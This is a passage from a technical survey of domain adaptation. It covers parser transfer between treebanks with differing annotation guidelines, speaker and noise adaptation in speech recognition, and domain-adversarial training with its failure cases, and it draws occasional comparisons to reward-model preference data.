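The winners, Sagae and Tsujii (2007), used raw text to improve their parser. In *Dependency Parsing and Domain Adaptation with LR Models and Parser Ensembles*, they trained two parsers on the Journal, one reading sentences forwards and the other backwards, and ran both on raw target text. They kept only the sentences that both parsers analysed identically, about 200,000 words, and retrained the forward parser with these added. Agreement was a good filter, since each parser scored between 78% and 79% on the development text but just above 90% on the sentences where they agreed.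 The retrained parser scored 82.1%.

A gain of over three points is substantial, but it mostly brought a weaker parser up to the level of a stronger one. On the chemistry abstracts, the adapted parser found the right head for 83.42% of words, and Dredze and colleagues' unadapted parser did so for 83.38%. Sagae and Tsujii also found that a vote among three parsers scored 81.9% on the development text without using any target text. Another team entered a parser based on structural correspondence learning that scored only 64.2%. This is weak evidence against the method because there was no unadapted version to compare it with.

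Outside resources did not help much either. Some teams entered existing parsers, often with hand-written grammars, in a separate class that allowed such resources. The best scored 78.5% on chemistry. Nivre (2007), in *Data-Driven Dependency Parsing across Languages and Domains*, thought these parsers' main problem was converting their output to the competition's annotation style, more than the chemistry itself.

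### Two rules for noun phrases

Dredze and colleagues then examined their parser's errors. Its accuracy on heads fell from 90% on held-out Journal text to 84% on the biomedical text. The error rate rose by 2 to 5 percentage points for verbs, adjectives, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions, by 9 points for nouns, and by 23 for digits. Digits account for less than 4% of the biomedical text and often come in strings such as "K=10% (3/29)", which have no counterpart in the annotated Journal text. Nouns account for 33%, so their 9-point rise explains roughly half of the six-point drop in accuracy.

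The Journal's annotators had simplified their work by leaving noun phrases flat, so in "the New York State Insurance Department", all the other words depend on "Department". The biomedical annotators marked more of the structure. In "the detoxication enzyme glutathione transferase P1-1", the last three words name the enzyme, and "enzyme" is the head of the whole phrase.

| Word | Head under the biomedical guidelines | Head chosen by the parser |
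|---|---|---|
| the | enzyme | P1-1 |
| detoxication | enzyme | P1-1 |
| enzyme | a word outside the phrase | P1-1 |
| glutathione | transferase | P1-1 |
| transferase | P1-1 | P1-1 |
| P1-1 | enzyme | a word outside the phrase |

The parser gets one head in six right, although its analysis is what the Journal's guidelines require. Raw biomedical text can't correct this, because the sentences would be the same whichever guidelines the annotators had used. A parser might still learn from the text that "glutathione" and "transferase" often occur together. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this problem falls under the joint error λ*.

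To confirm that nouns were the problem, Dredze and colleagues gave a simpler parser the correct links between nouns in the biomedical text, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 87%. This supports their diagnosis but probably overstates it, because some of those links would have been hard under any guidelines. Correct links would also have raised accuracy on Journal text, but the researchers did not report by how much.

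Some of the trouble with nouns comes from differences in the writing. The Journal sets off a description with commas, as in "Howard Mosher, president and chief executive officer,", while the biomedical abstracts put "enzyme" and its name side by side with no comma. This is covariate shift, and raw text might help with it. The annotation guidelines also caused covariate shift by changing the parser's input. The biomedical annotators tagged gene and protein names as common nouns, so the share of words tagged as proper nouns fell from nearly 10% in the Journal to 0.24% in the abstracts, and every feature that relied on the proper-noun tag became useless.

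Unknown words are a rival explanation. The error rate rose by 4 points for links between two words that both occurred in the training text, by 15 when one was missing and by 26 when both were. Dredze and colleagues argued that the guidelines caused these errors too, because most of the unknown words were nouns. But the same pattern would appear if the unknown words were the cause.

In *Learning Domain Differences Automatically for Dependency Parsing Adaptation*, Yu, Zhao and Bai (2013) separated the two explanations using a different biomedical treebank. Given correct part-of-speech tags, a parser trained on the Journal found 85.2% of heads and one trained on biomedical text found 89.6%. They then made the biomedical parser treat every word missing from the Journal as unknown, and its accuracy fell by only 0.11 points. Limiting both parsers to features that occur in both treebanks hardly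 changed the gap. The shared features behaved differently in the two treebanks, with about 16% of them indicating a link significantly more often in one than in the other. Most of the Journal parser's errors involved noun phrases and coordination, and Yu and colleagues trace these mainly to the annotation standards.

Unfamiliar words still did some harm through the tags. The gap between the two parsers grew from 4.4 to 7.0 points when automatic taggers supplied the tags.

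A modest number of labelled sentences from the target domain helped much more than raw text had. Yu and colleagues used the Journal parser's mistakes on labelled biomedical sentences to learn which of its features were unreliable. With 2,000 such sentences, their adapted parser did about as well as one trained on all 14,326.

In *Domain Adaptation in Dependency Parsing via Transformation Based Error Driven Learning*, Mukherjee and Kübler (2018) faced a starker mismatch. Their target was a treebank of spontaneous dialogue with 31 relation labels, nine of which never occur in the Wall Street Journal, so a parser trained there could not produce them. From a small labelled sample of dialogue, they learned correction rules of the form "if a word and its head have these tags, change the label to X". The rules raised accuracy by about 10 points. Among the later self-training results they cite on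 the 2007 data, the largest gain is 1.6 points.

The instructions given to raters are the closest equivalent to annotation guidelines for reward models. A developer cannot detect a change in those instructions from unlabelled responses, but can read both versions. The parsing results suggest that a few thousand comparisons made under the new version might be enough to correct the model, even though each comparison supplies only one label.

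### Self-training under shared guidelines

Raw text had looked much more promising a year before the competition. In *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*, McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006) moved a constituency parser, which groups words into nested phrases, from the Journal to the Brown corpus, whose parsed sections are mostly fiction. Both corpora use Penn Treebank-style bracketing. The parser's F1 score combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that it finds.

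Their system had two stages: a parser produced its 50 most probable analyses of each sentence, and a *reranker*, a second model with over a million features more detailed than the parser's, selected one. For self-training, they ran both stages on 2.5 million raw sentences from the *Los Angeles Times*, added the selected analyses to the Journal data, and retrained the parser. The parser was therefore trained on somewhat better analyses than its own top choices, which may be why retraining did not simply reinforce its mistakes.

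The parser scored 82.9 on Brown alone, 85.2 with the reranker, and 87.8 with the reranker and self-training. A parser and reranker trained on labelled Brown text scored 88.4. Self-training closed about 80% of the gap that remained after reranking, without any labelled fiction.

It had also done so without any unlabelled fiction. The raw text was news, like the source, so the method produced a better parser of English more than it adapted one to fiction. When McClosky and colleagues added automatically parsed Brown text, the two-stage system's score fell from 86.6 to 86.1, and they could not explain why. There were only about 20,000 of these sentences, which may have been too few. *Adapting WSJ-trained parsers to the British National Corpus using in-domain self-training* reports that adding a million automatically parsed sentences from the target corpus improved results by 1.7% on that corpus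 and by 0.4% on the Journal.

The benefit also shrank as the text became less like the Journal. On Switchboard, which resembles the Journal much less than Brown does, reranking raised the score from 74.0 to 75.9 and self-training added only another 1.1 points.

### Web text in 2012

Petrov and McDonald's competition, known as SANCL after the workshop that hosted it, removed most of the problem that had dominated in 2007 by using the same annotation standard for the Journal sentences and the new web treebank. This standard differed significantly from the original Penn Treebank's in its treatment of noun phrases. Teams received 30,060 parsed Journal sentences and between 27,000 and two million raw sentences from each of five web domains. They developed their systems on emails and weblogs and were tested on questions and answers, newsgroups and reviews.

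The next table compares the organisers' baseline, a dependency parser trained only on the Journal, with the best entry in the dependency track, from the team DCU-Paris13. The scores are the percentages of words given the right head and label.

| Test text | Baseline | DCU-Paris13 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| Newsgroups | 81.6 | 85.4 |
| Reviews | 78.1 | 83.9 |
| Wall Street Journal | 89.4 | 89.7 |

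DCU-Paris13 combined several parsers, used a reranker, self-trained on the raw web text and cleaned up the input. Petrov and McDonald were unsure whether combined systems like this were more robust to new domains or just better parsers overall. The last row suggests that this one was more robust, since it gained nearly 5 points on web text and almost nothing on the Journal. It still scored about 6 points lower on the web than on the Journal, so the domain problem remains even when the guidelines match.

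McClosky, Che and colleagues (2012) report the effect of self-training alone in *Stanford's System for Parsing the English Web*. Without a reranker, self-training raised F1 from 78.3 to 80.9 on emails and from 83.1 to 85.3 on weblogs. With a reranker, the gains were smaller, from 79.4 to 81.1 on emails and from 85.4 to 85.6 on weblogs. Here too, a strong parser already has some of what adaptation gives a weak one.

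This competition also had inconsistent labels. Human annotators had marked phrases, and a program converted these into dependencies. The program was built mainly for the Journal, and on web text it often mistook a list without "and" for a series of descriptions of one thing. The organisers left the errors in so that others could reproduce the data. Dependency parsers trained on the Journal could not learn these errors, but a team that parsed phrases and then ran the same converter reproduced them automatically and got credit. Petrov and McDonald called this a "spurious domain shift".

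The successes therefore differed from the 2007 failure in three ways. The guidelines matched, the parsers that gained most started from a weaker position, and some teams had far more raw text. For the transcripts and noun phrases, I think the guidelines mattered most. But Sagae and Tsujii's gain shows that some progress is possible despite a mismatch, and none of these studies applied one adaptation method to the same text under two sets of guidelines.

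### Common guidelines, and parsing since

Universal Dependencies is an attempt to give all treebanks one set of guidelines, and it now covers more than 100 languages. *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) describes adopting common guidelines as a first step and applying them consistently as a challenge likely to remain for years.

Zeldes and Schneider (2023), in *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?*, measured how closer agreement between treebanks affects parsing scores. They tracked the two largest English treebanks in Universal Dependencies, the English Web Treebank (EWT) and the multi-genre GUM corpus, through six releases as the maintainers corrected errors and reconciled their annotation practices. The GUM documents stayed the same throughout, so changes in the scores came mostly from changes in the annotation.

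| Training treebank | Test treebank | Earliest release (%) | Latest release (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUM | EWT | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| EWT | EWT | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| EWT | GUM | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| GUM | GUM | 87.9 | 89.5 |

Editing the labels reduced the disadvantage of training on GUM and testing on EWT from 8.5 points to 6.6. The disadvantage of training on EWT and testing on GUM grew slightly, from 4.0 to 4.7, because GUM had become easier to learn from its own data. The edits gained 2.5 points in one direction, about what self-training often gains, and much less in the other.

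EWT and GUM still differ on the heads of some noun phrases. The head of "Sri Lanka" is "Lanka" in EWT and "Sri" in GUM, and the head of "Marvel Consultants, Inc." is "Inc." in EWT but would be "Consultants" in GUM. A parser trained on both treebanks did slightly worse on each than a parser trained on that treebank alone. Zeldes and Schneider attribute this to differences in genre and possibly to the remaining inconsistencies.

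Parsing scores on the child transcripts have improved more. *UD-English-CHILDES* (Yang, Ju and colleagues, 2025) brought existing annotations for 11 children, including the child from the 2007 test, into line with Universal Dependencies. Stanza, an off-the-shelf parser, then found the right head for 89.5% of words overall, 91.0% in the parents' speech and 87.2% in the children's. The best score in 2007 was 62.5%. The sentences differ and parsers have improved, but most of the 27-point difference probably comes from the annotation guidelines, because parsers in 2007 were already finding 83% of heads in chemistry abstracts full of unknown words.

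Text other than news is still harder to parse. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) tested language models and a conventionally trained parser on dialogue, forum posts, law, literature and reviews, and all of them did much worse than on news. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did poorly on all five domains, though these models are old and one from late 2026 might do far better. Continued pretraining on raw target text also transferred poorly to parsing. The best average score came from a treebank generated with the help of a language model, together with pretraining designed for phrases.

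A prompted language model has to match the treebank's conventions as well as understand the sentence, so low scores may partly reflect the old problem with annotation guidelines. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing Accuracy of LLMs* (2025) reports better accuracy when the model predicts parts of speech first, then heads, then relations. It also fine-tunes models on parsed sentences, which teach the conventions directly.

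Training on raw text alone still gives mixed results. *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping* (2026) tested how well a multilingual model's internal features could be used to identify syntactic heads in languages with no labelled training data. In one version of the method, further training on raw text raised the score by 2.6 points for Belarusian and 2.0 for Buryat, changed it by less than 0.3 for six other languages, and lowered it by 1.6 for Breton.

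## Speech recognition: adapting to speakers, rooms and accents

Parsers transferred badly when annotators changed what counted as a correct answer, but in speech recognition the correct answer hardly changes between domains. Two people who read the same sentence aloud should get the same transcript, however different they sound. Domains differ almost entirely in their input. By the mid-1990s, researchers could adapt a recogniser to a new speaker with minutes, and sometimes seconds, of speech.

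### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser compares its output with a human transcript. A scoring program aligns the two and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. It then divides by N, the number of words in the human transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "please turn the heating down in the back room", and the recogniser outputs "please turn heating down in the bath room now". It has deleted "the", substituted "bath" for "back" and inserted "now". That makes three errors for nine spoken words, a word error rate of 33%. The rate can exceed 100%, because there is no limit on insertions. All errors count equally, so missing "not" raises the rate as much as missing "the".

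### Averaging old parameters with new evidence

Recognisers in the 1990s cut speech into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and described each frame with a few dozen numbers. A hidden Markov model represented each speech sound as a short sequence of states. Each state had several Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions over the frames it could produce, and each mean was roughly a typical frame for one way of pronouncing part of a sound. A speaker-independent recogniser learned these means from many people, so they did not exactly fit any individual speaker.

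Gauvain and Lee (1994), in *Maximum a posteriori estimation for multivariate Gaussian mixture observations of Markov chains*, presented a general framework for correcting them. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation treats the old mean μ₀ as prior evidence and averages it with frames from the new speaker:

μ̂ = (τμ₀ + Σ γₜxₜ) / (τ + Σ γₜ)

Here xₜ is the new speaker's frame at time t, γₜ is the probability that this particular Gaussian produced it, and τ is the number of frames the old mean counts as. Suppose the frames are single numbers, the old mean is 2.0 and τ is 10. After five frames averaging 3.0 from the new speaker, the adapted mean is (20 + 15) / 15, or 2.33. After 90 such frames it is 2.9. If the speaker never makes the sound, the mean stays at 2.0.

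In an earlier conference paper, *MAP Estimation of Continuous Density HMM*, Gauvain and Lee tested the method on 12 speakers from Resource Management, a collection of read sentences with a small vocabulary and a restricted grammar. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Speech from the new speaker | Trained on that speaker only | Adapted from a general model | Adapted from separate models for men and women |
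|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.9 | 11.5 |
| 2 minutes | 31.5 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 minutes | 12.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 30 minutes | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The source data made a very large difference when there were two minutes of speech, but almost none when there were thirty. Ben-David and colleagues' calculation for product reviews also implied that source data loses its value as target labels accumulate. A developer who uses MAP adaptation doesn't have to decide when to discard the source data, because its weight in the average shrinks automatically.

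Adapting the model to two minutes of speech cut the error rate by 51% for the women and 22% for the men, which suggests that the general model fitted women's voices less well. Using separate models for men and women removed some of that mismatch before any adaptation, and required only a record of each speaker's sex.

### Moving all the means together

MAP adaptation cannot correct a sound that the new speaker has not yet made. Leggetter and Woodland (1995), in *Maximum likelihood linear regression for speaker adaptation*, dealt with this by moving many means with the same linear transform:

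μ̂ = Aμ + b

The method chooses the matrix A and the vector b to make the new speaker's frames as probable as possible. Suppose, in one dimension, that three sounds have means of 1, 2 and 3, and the new speaker's versions of the first two average 1.3 and 2.5. The line through these points maps a mean μ to 1.2μ + 0.1, so the method moves the third mean to 3.7, even though the adaptation data has no example of that sound. MAP adaptation would leave it at 3. The prediction is reasonable because a difference such as a shorter vocal tract affects many sounds in related ways.

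Leggetter and Woodland's recogniser had about 10,700 Gaussians, each with a mean of 39 numbers, for a total of about 416,000 numbers. A single transform has 39 × 40 = 1,560. With more speech, they could group similar Gaussians and learn a transform for each group. They also tested on 12 Resource Management speakers.

| Sentences from the new speaker | Transforms | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
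| 0 | – | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 600 (all means retrained) | – | 1.8 |

Adaptation began to help after three sentences, an average of 11 seconds of speech. At that rate, 40 sentences last about two and a half minutes, and they closed 64% of the gap between the general recogniser and one retrained for the speaker. (The error rates start much lower than Gauvain and Lee's because the underlying recogniser was more detailed, so the two tables do not show which method is better.)

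The form of the transforms mattered as well as the number of adjustable parameters. Leggetter and Woodland also tried 300 simpler transforms that adjusted each of the 39 numbers separately. These had as many parameters as the 15 full transforms, 23,400, but gave an error rate of 3.2% instead of 2.7%. The full transforms could represent how a change in one number goes with changes in others.

### Adapting without a transcript

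All these results used correct transcripts of the new speaker's sentences. Leggetter and Woodland also adapted the general recogniser using its own transcripts of the sentences, a form of pseudo-labelling. With 40 sentences, the error rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher than with correct transcripts.

Pseudo-labelling is safer here than it was in parsing. The general recogniser already got about 96% of words right, and each transform draws on frames from many sounds, so a few wrong words have little influence on it. The recogniser's errors were also mostly random, whereas a Journal parser that analysed biomedical noun phrases by the Journal's rules made the same error every time.

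Transcription conventions vary, for example in how to write abbreviations, hesitations and unfinished words. A short program can usually remove these differences, but no comparably simple program can turn one group's preferences into another's. Before comparing datasets, *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2020) converted one collection's transcripts to lower case, deleted the punctuation and changed abbreviations such as "mr." to "mister".

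### Adaptation in neural recognisers

Neural networks later replaced the Gaussians, and researchers applied both ideas to them. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (Bell, Fainberg and colleagues, 2020) groups the methods by what they change. Some adjust a small set of parameters for each speaker, much as Leggetter and Woodland did. Others adjust more of the network but penalise large departures from its original parameters or predictions, which is similar to MAP adaptation. Others leave the network unchanged and give it a summary of the speaker's voice, such as an *i-vector*, as an extra input.

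Bell and colleagues combined 356 comparisons from 47 studies. Adaptation reduced errors by an average of 9.7%, which would lower an error rate of 10% to about 9%. The average reduction was 12.8% with human transcripts and 8% without. Adaptation helped more with accents, children's voices and disordered speech than with ordinary new speakers, because the original mismatch was larger.

These gains are much smaller than the 37% that Leggetter and Woodland obtained from 40 sentences, and they may still somewhat overstate the typical benefit, since Bell and colleagues favoured papers that introduced a method or had many citations. Adaptation helped recognisers trained on thousands of hours of speech about as much as those trained on 50 hours or less. Bell and colleagues suspect that larger training sets did not reduce the gains because researchers with more training data also choose harder tests.

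### The human-parity claims

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that a Microsoft team's recogniser had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. The team used a standard test with two parts, Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. To measure human performance, the team added the recordings to the weekly work of a transcription company, where one person transcribed them and a second corrected the result.

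Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM doubted the human error rates. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they hired three transcribers who listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth who checked their work. The table shows both teams' word error rates in percent.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
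| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Microsoft's claim was true of transcribers doing routine work, but more careful ones did better, especially on CallHome. Even the least accurate of IBM's three transcribers had an error rate of 7.8% there after checking. IBM competed with Microsoft, but the stricter standard also counted against IBM's own recogniser.

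Switchboard also hardly tested recognisers on new speakers. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of its 40 test speakers appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. They trained their recogniser on almost 2,000 hours of Switchboard-style conversations and only 15 hours of CallHome. Its error rate was nearly twice as high on CallHome as on Switchboard, while the best human transcriber's was a third higher.

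*WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial recognisers on 50 real call-centre conversations. Their word error rates were between 16.5% and 19.2%. On Switchboard and CallHome, the same recognisers had error rates of about 11% and 17%, roughly double the best published figures of 5% and 9%.

The doubling on Switchboard and CallHome is due partly to harder test conditions, not only to weaker recognisers. Researchers usually cut the test recordings into segments of speech beforehand and use a language model fitted to that kind of conversation. Szymański and colleagues gave the commercial systems five-minute stretches of audio without either aid, as in ordinary use. They worked at Avaya, a call-centre technology company, and for legal reasons could not release the calls or name the recognisers, so nobody else can check the call-centre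 figures.

### Tests across datasets

Likhomanenko and colleagues trained the same kind of network on five public datasets, separately and together, and tested every version on every dataset. The table shows some of the word error rates, in percent, without a separate language model. Common Voice consists of sentences that volunteers read into their own microphones.

| Training data | Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean) | TED talks | Telephone (Switchboard) | Common Voice |
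|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.7 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 29.9 |
| TED talks | 12.4 | 7.9 | 23.6 | 36.7 |
| Telephone | 14.4 | 12.4 | 6.9 | 50.7 |
| Common Voice | 36.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 15.4 |
| All five datasets | 2.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 13.2 |

The recogniser trained on audiobooks made ten times as many errors on telephone calls as on audiobooks. But the one trained on all five datasets did better on each than a recogniser trained on that dataset alone. In parsing, by contrast, a parser trained on two English treebanks did slightly worse on each than a parser trained on that treebank alone. The speech result suggests that the joint error λ* is small, since a single model can do well on all five datasets. Some of the improvement comes from having more training data, but more data would not have helped so consistently if the transcripts had followed seriously conflicting rules.

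The next test used public videos from social media, which none of the five datasets contain. Likhomanenko and colleagues then continued training the combined recogniser on small amounts of transcribed video. The results are again word error rates in percent, without a separate language model.

| Training data | Clean videos | Noisy videos | Very noisy videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (960 hours) | 28.5 | 37.6 | 50.3 |
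| All five datasets (about 4,500 hours) | 16.0 | 22.4 | 32.9 |
| The same, then 10 minutes of video | 15.5 | 21.6 | 31.3 |
| The same, then 1 hour of video | 14.0 | 19.2 | 28.3 |
| The same, then 10 hours of video | 12.6 | 17.8 | 27.2 |
| Video only (5,000 hours) | 14.6 | 19.1 | 27.9 |

With one hour of video, the combined recogniser performed roughly as well as one trained on 5,000 hours of video. A developer who had only one hour might do a little worse, because Likhomanenko and colleagues tuned their training settings on validation data, and their validation set for video contains 14.4 hours of transcribed speech.

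Each word is a label, as in part-of-speech tagging, and these videos contain about 9,000 words an hour. At the pace of Saon and colleagues' transcribers, an hour of audio takes 14 to 16 hours to transcribe and check. If a careful comparison of two long answers takes three minutes, the same amount of time would produce only about 300 preference labels.

### Simulating a noisy room

Adapting to rooms and background noise takes less work. A developer can add a recording of traffic to clean speech, or apply an echo measured in a real room, and keep the original transcript, because neither changes what the speaker said. This produces as much labelled data as the developer needs for a domain where transcription would be slow.

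Likhomanenko and colleagues tested this on CHiME-6, a set of conversations recorded in people's homes by distant microphones. The audiobook recogniser got 79.6% of words wrong, the combined recogniser 56.9%, and the combined recogniser with simulated noise and echo 51.7%. That last figure is close to the official baseline of 51.3%, from a system trained on CHiME-6 itself and supported by a language model. The best single system in that year's competition got 38.6% of words wrong, so simulation replaced only part of the real data.

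A developer of reward models could alter responses in a similar way, for example by changing the formatting or adding spelling mistakes. But someone would have to check that people's preferences stayed the same, since some readers care about formatting.

### Gaps between groups of speakers

An average error rate can hide large differences between speakers. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans, matched by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when the researchers compared identical phrases, so they attributed it to how the recognisers handled pronunciation rather than grammar or vocabulary. This is covariate shift, because the words and the correct transcript were the same and only the sound differed.

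Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. The samples averaged 15 seconds. The average error rate for Black speakers was less than twice that for white speakers, but the share of nearly useless transcripts was more than ten times as high. Error rates were highest for Black men, and the gap with white speakers was wider for those who made heavier use of African American Vernacular English.

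Methods for reducing such gaps had existed for 25 years. In *A Comparative Study of Speaker Adaptation Techniques*, Neumeyer, Sankar and Digalakis (1995) say that their earlier adaptation methods had brought accuracy on non-native speakers close to that on native ones. But speaker adaptation requires knowing which recordings come from the same person, and Bell and colleagues note that many services, such as anonymous voice search, do not have this information. Recognisers for these services have to learn about accents in their original training.

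The figures from Koenecke's study and from the call centres describe systems sold in 2020. They show how much an average can hide, but they are too old to indicate how large the gaps by accent, dialect or recording condition are in 2026 recognisers, many of which were trained on far more varied speech.

### Whisper: broad training data in place of adaptation

OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of internet audio with existing transcripts, about 150 times as much as Likhomanenko and colleagues' combined training set. Its developers call the method weak supervision because nobody checked most of the transcripts. The recordings covered many languages, accents, speaking styles and levels of background noise.

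*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) compares Whisper with a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech. The two made about the same number of errors on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, although Whisper had not trained on that dataset. On other English datasets, Whisper made on average less than half as many errors. Testing only on LibriSpeech would have missed this difference. Likhomanenko and colleagues had earlier found that scores on clean LibriSpeech were among the poorest predictors of accuracy on videos and that scores on TED talks were the best, though they compared only a handful of recognisers.

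*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that large, varied datasets can substitute for careful curation and complicated training methods. Whisper made much of the older adaptation work unnecessary for ordinary use, as BERT did in sentiment classification. Unlike BERT's pretraining, which needed no labels, Whisper's training required a transcript for every recording.

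The internet contains many transcripts, most of them attempts to write down the words someone said. Their mistakes add noise, but a larger and more varied collection still gives a better picture of the one rule underlying them. But if the people behind different preference datasets want different things, more datasets will cover more subjects and styles without settling which group's preferences the reward model should follow.

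## Domain-adversarial training and negative transfer

Whisper's developers could train on many kinds of speech because the internet supplied transcripts for all of them. When only the source domain has labels, an approach based on Ben-David and colleagues' bound is to make a network's internal features have the same distribution for source and target text. The distance d is then small, and a classifier that does well on the source may also do well on the target. *Domain-adversarial training* produces such features by penalising those that reveal the domain. It can work, but it can also make a model perform worse than it would with no adaptation, and theorists have worked out some of the reasons.

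### How the network is built

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) presented the first version of domain-adversarial training, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller account. The network has three parts. An *encoder* turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. A *task classifier* predicts the label from the features, and a *domain classifier* predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target domain. The domain classifier needs no annotation, because the developer knows where each example came from.

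All three parts train together on one formula:

E = L_task(source) − α [L_domain(source) + L_domain(target)]

Each L is an average loss, and α sets the strength of the penalty. (Ganin and colleagues write α as λ, which is unrelated to the joint error λ*.) Training changes the task classifier to lower E by predicting source labels better, and the domain classifier to raise E by identifying domains better. It changes the encoder to lower E, which favours features that help the task classifier and hinder the domain classifier. In kitchen reviews, a feature that responds only to "dishwasher-safe" is useful for the task but reveals the domain. A feature that responds to any kind of praise is just as useful and reveals much less about the domain.

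Standard training software lowers a single loss, so Ganin and colleagues put a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the domain classifier. Features pass through it unchanged. When the software calculates how to change each weight, the layer multiplies the domain classifier's contribution by −α before it reaches the encoder. Suppose that increasing one encoder weight raises the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. Without the layer, the two rates would add up to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training would increase the weight. With the layer and an α of 1, they add up to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so training decreases it.

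The formula covers the first two terms of the bound. L_task stands in for the source error, and the estimate of d falls to zero when the domain classifier does no better than chance on the learned features. The formula has no term for λ*, which nobody can measure without target labels.

### Results on reviews and images

Ganin and colleagues tested a small version on the four Amazon domains. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over the twelve source-target pairs for two kinds of input.

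| Input | Linear classifier | Network, no adaptation | Domain-adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and two-word phrases | 76.0 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Features from Chen and colleagues' autoencoder | 80.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 |

On the original words, the adversarial network beat the unadapted one on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two, but the average gain was only 0.2 points. The estimated distance between domains did fall, so a lack of alignment doesn't explain the small gain. The autoencoder's features helped more, adding between 4 and 5 points to every classifier's accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues found that adversarial training with BERT did worse than no adaptation.

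Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation to choose settings for their review experiments without target labels. They trained a classifier on the source, used it to label target reviews, trained a second classifier on those labels, and tested the second on labelled source reviews. If the first classifier mislabelled the target reviews badly, the second should do badly on the source.

Gains were much larger on images. After training on about 500,000 synthetic pictures of numbers, the network closed almost 80% of the gap between a source-only model and a target-trained one on photographs of house numbers. The synthetic pictures and the photographs differ mainly in background, lighting and lettering, which an encoder can discard without losing the digit. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the method had failed to adapt between handwritten digits and house numbers, which seem closely related.

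### Perfect alignment with the labels reversed

Zhao and colleagues prove with a small counterexample that a low source error and a small distance are not enough. Each input is a single number x, which the encoder turns into a feature z.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uniform between −1 and 0 | Uniform between 1 and 2 |
| Inputs with label 1 | x above −0.5 | x below 1.5 |
| Encoder | z = x + 1 | z = x − 1 |
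| Features | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Features with label 1 | z above 0.5 | z below 0.5 |

Before encoding, a classifier that answers 1 for every x between −0.5 and 1.5 is right about every input in both domains, so λ* is 0. After encoding, the two domains have identical features but opposite labels. The source input −0.3 and the target input 1.7 both become 0.7, and their labels are 1 and 0. A classifier can give only one answer at 0.7, so it is wrong in exactly one domain, and the same is true of every other value of z. Therefore, for any classifier that uses these features:

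source error + target error = 1

A classifier with a source error of 5% has a target error of 95%, and improving it on the source makes it worse on the target. The bound still holds because the joint error λ* has risen from 0 to 1, which allows a target error of 1 even when the source error and the divergence between domains are both 0. But a developer can measure only the source error and the divergence, and by both measures the training has succeeded completely.

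An encoder that mapped target inputs to z = 2 − x would have solved the problem, because label 1 would then lie above 0.5 in both domains and a single classifier could be correct on every input. This encoder and the original one produce the same task loss and the same domain loss, so source labels and unlabeled target inputs provide no basis for choosing between them.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019), written at the same time as Zhao and colleagues' work, gives a second example, with two input variables and a label that depends only on the second. Suppose the variables are the brevity and the accuracy of an answer, and people prefer accuracy. In the source, all the accurate answers are long and all the inaccurate ones are short. In the target, this is reversed. Each variable on its own has the same distribution in both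 domains, so an encoder that keeps either one alone aligns the domains perfectly. Either variable also predicts every source label. However, a classifier trained on the source gets every target label right if the encoder keeps accuracy and every one wrong if it keeps brevity.

The labelling rule here is the same in both domains, so this is pure covariate shift, and a representation that works perfectly in both exists. Johansson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no method can succeed in such a case without further assumptions.

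They also proved that encoding the inputs as features can lower the distance between domains but can never lower λ*. Every classifier that uses the features is also a classifier of the original inputs, so the best classifier on the features can't do better than the best one on the inputs. Adversarial training reduces the distance between domains, which the developer can measure, but may raise λ*, which she can't.

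These examples are worst cases, built to make a logical point. In product reviews, both domains share words such as "excellent", which probably makes the correct alignment much easier for a network to find than a reversed one. The examples show that success depends on shared features like these, and we can't tell from the training loss whether they were present.

### Different proportions of labels

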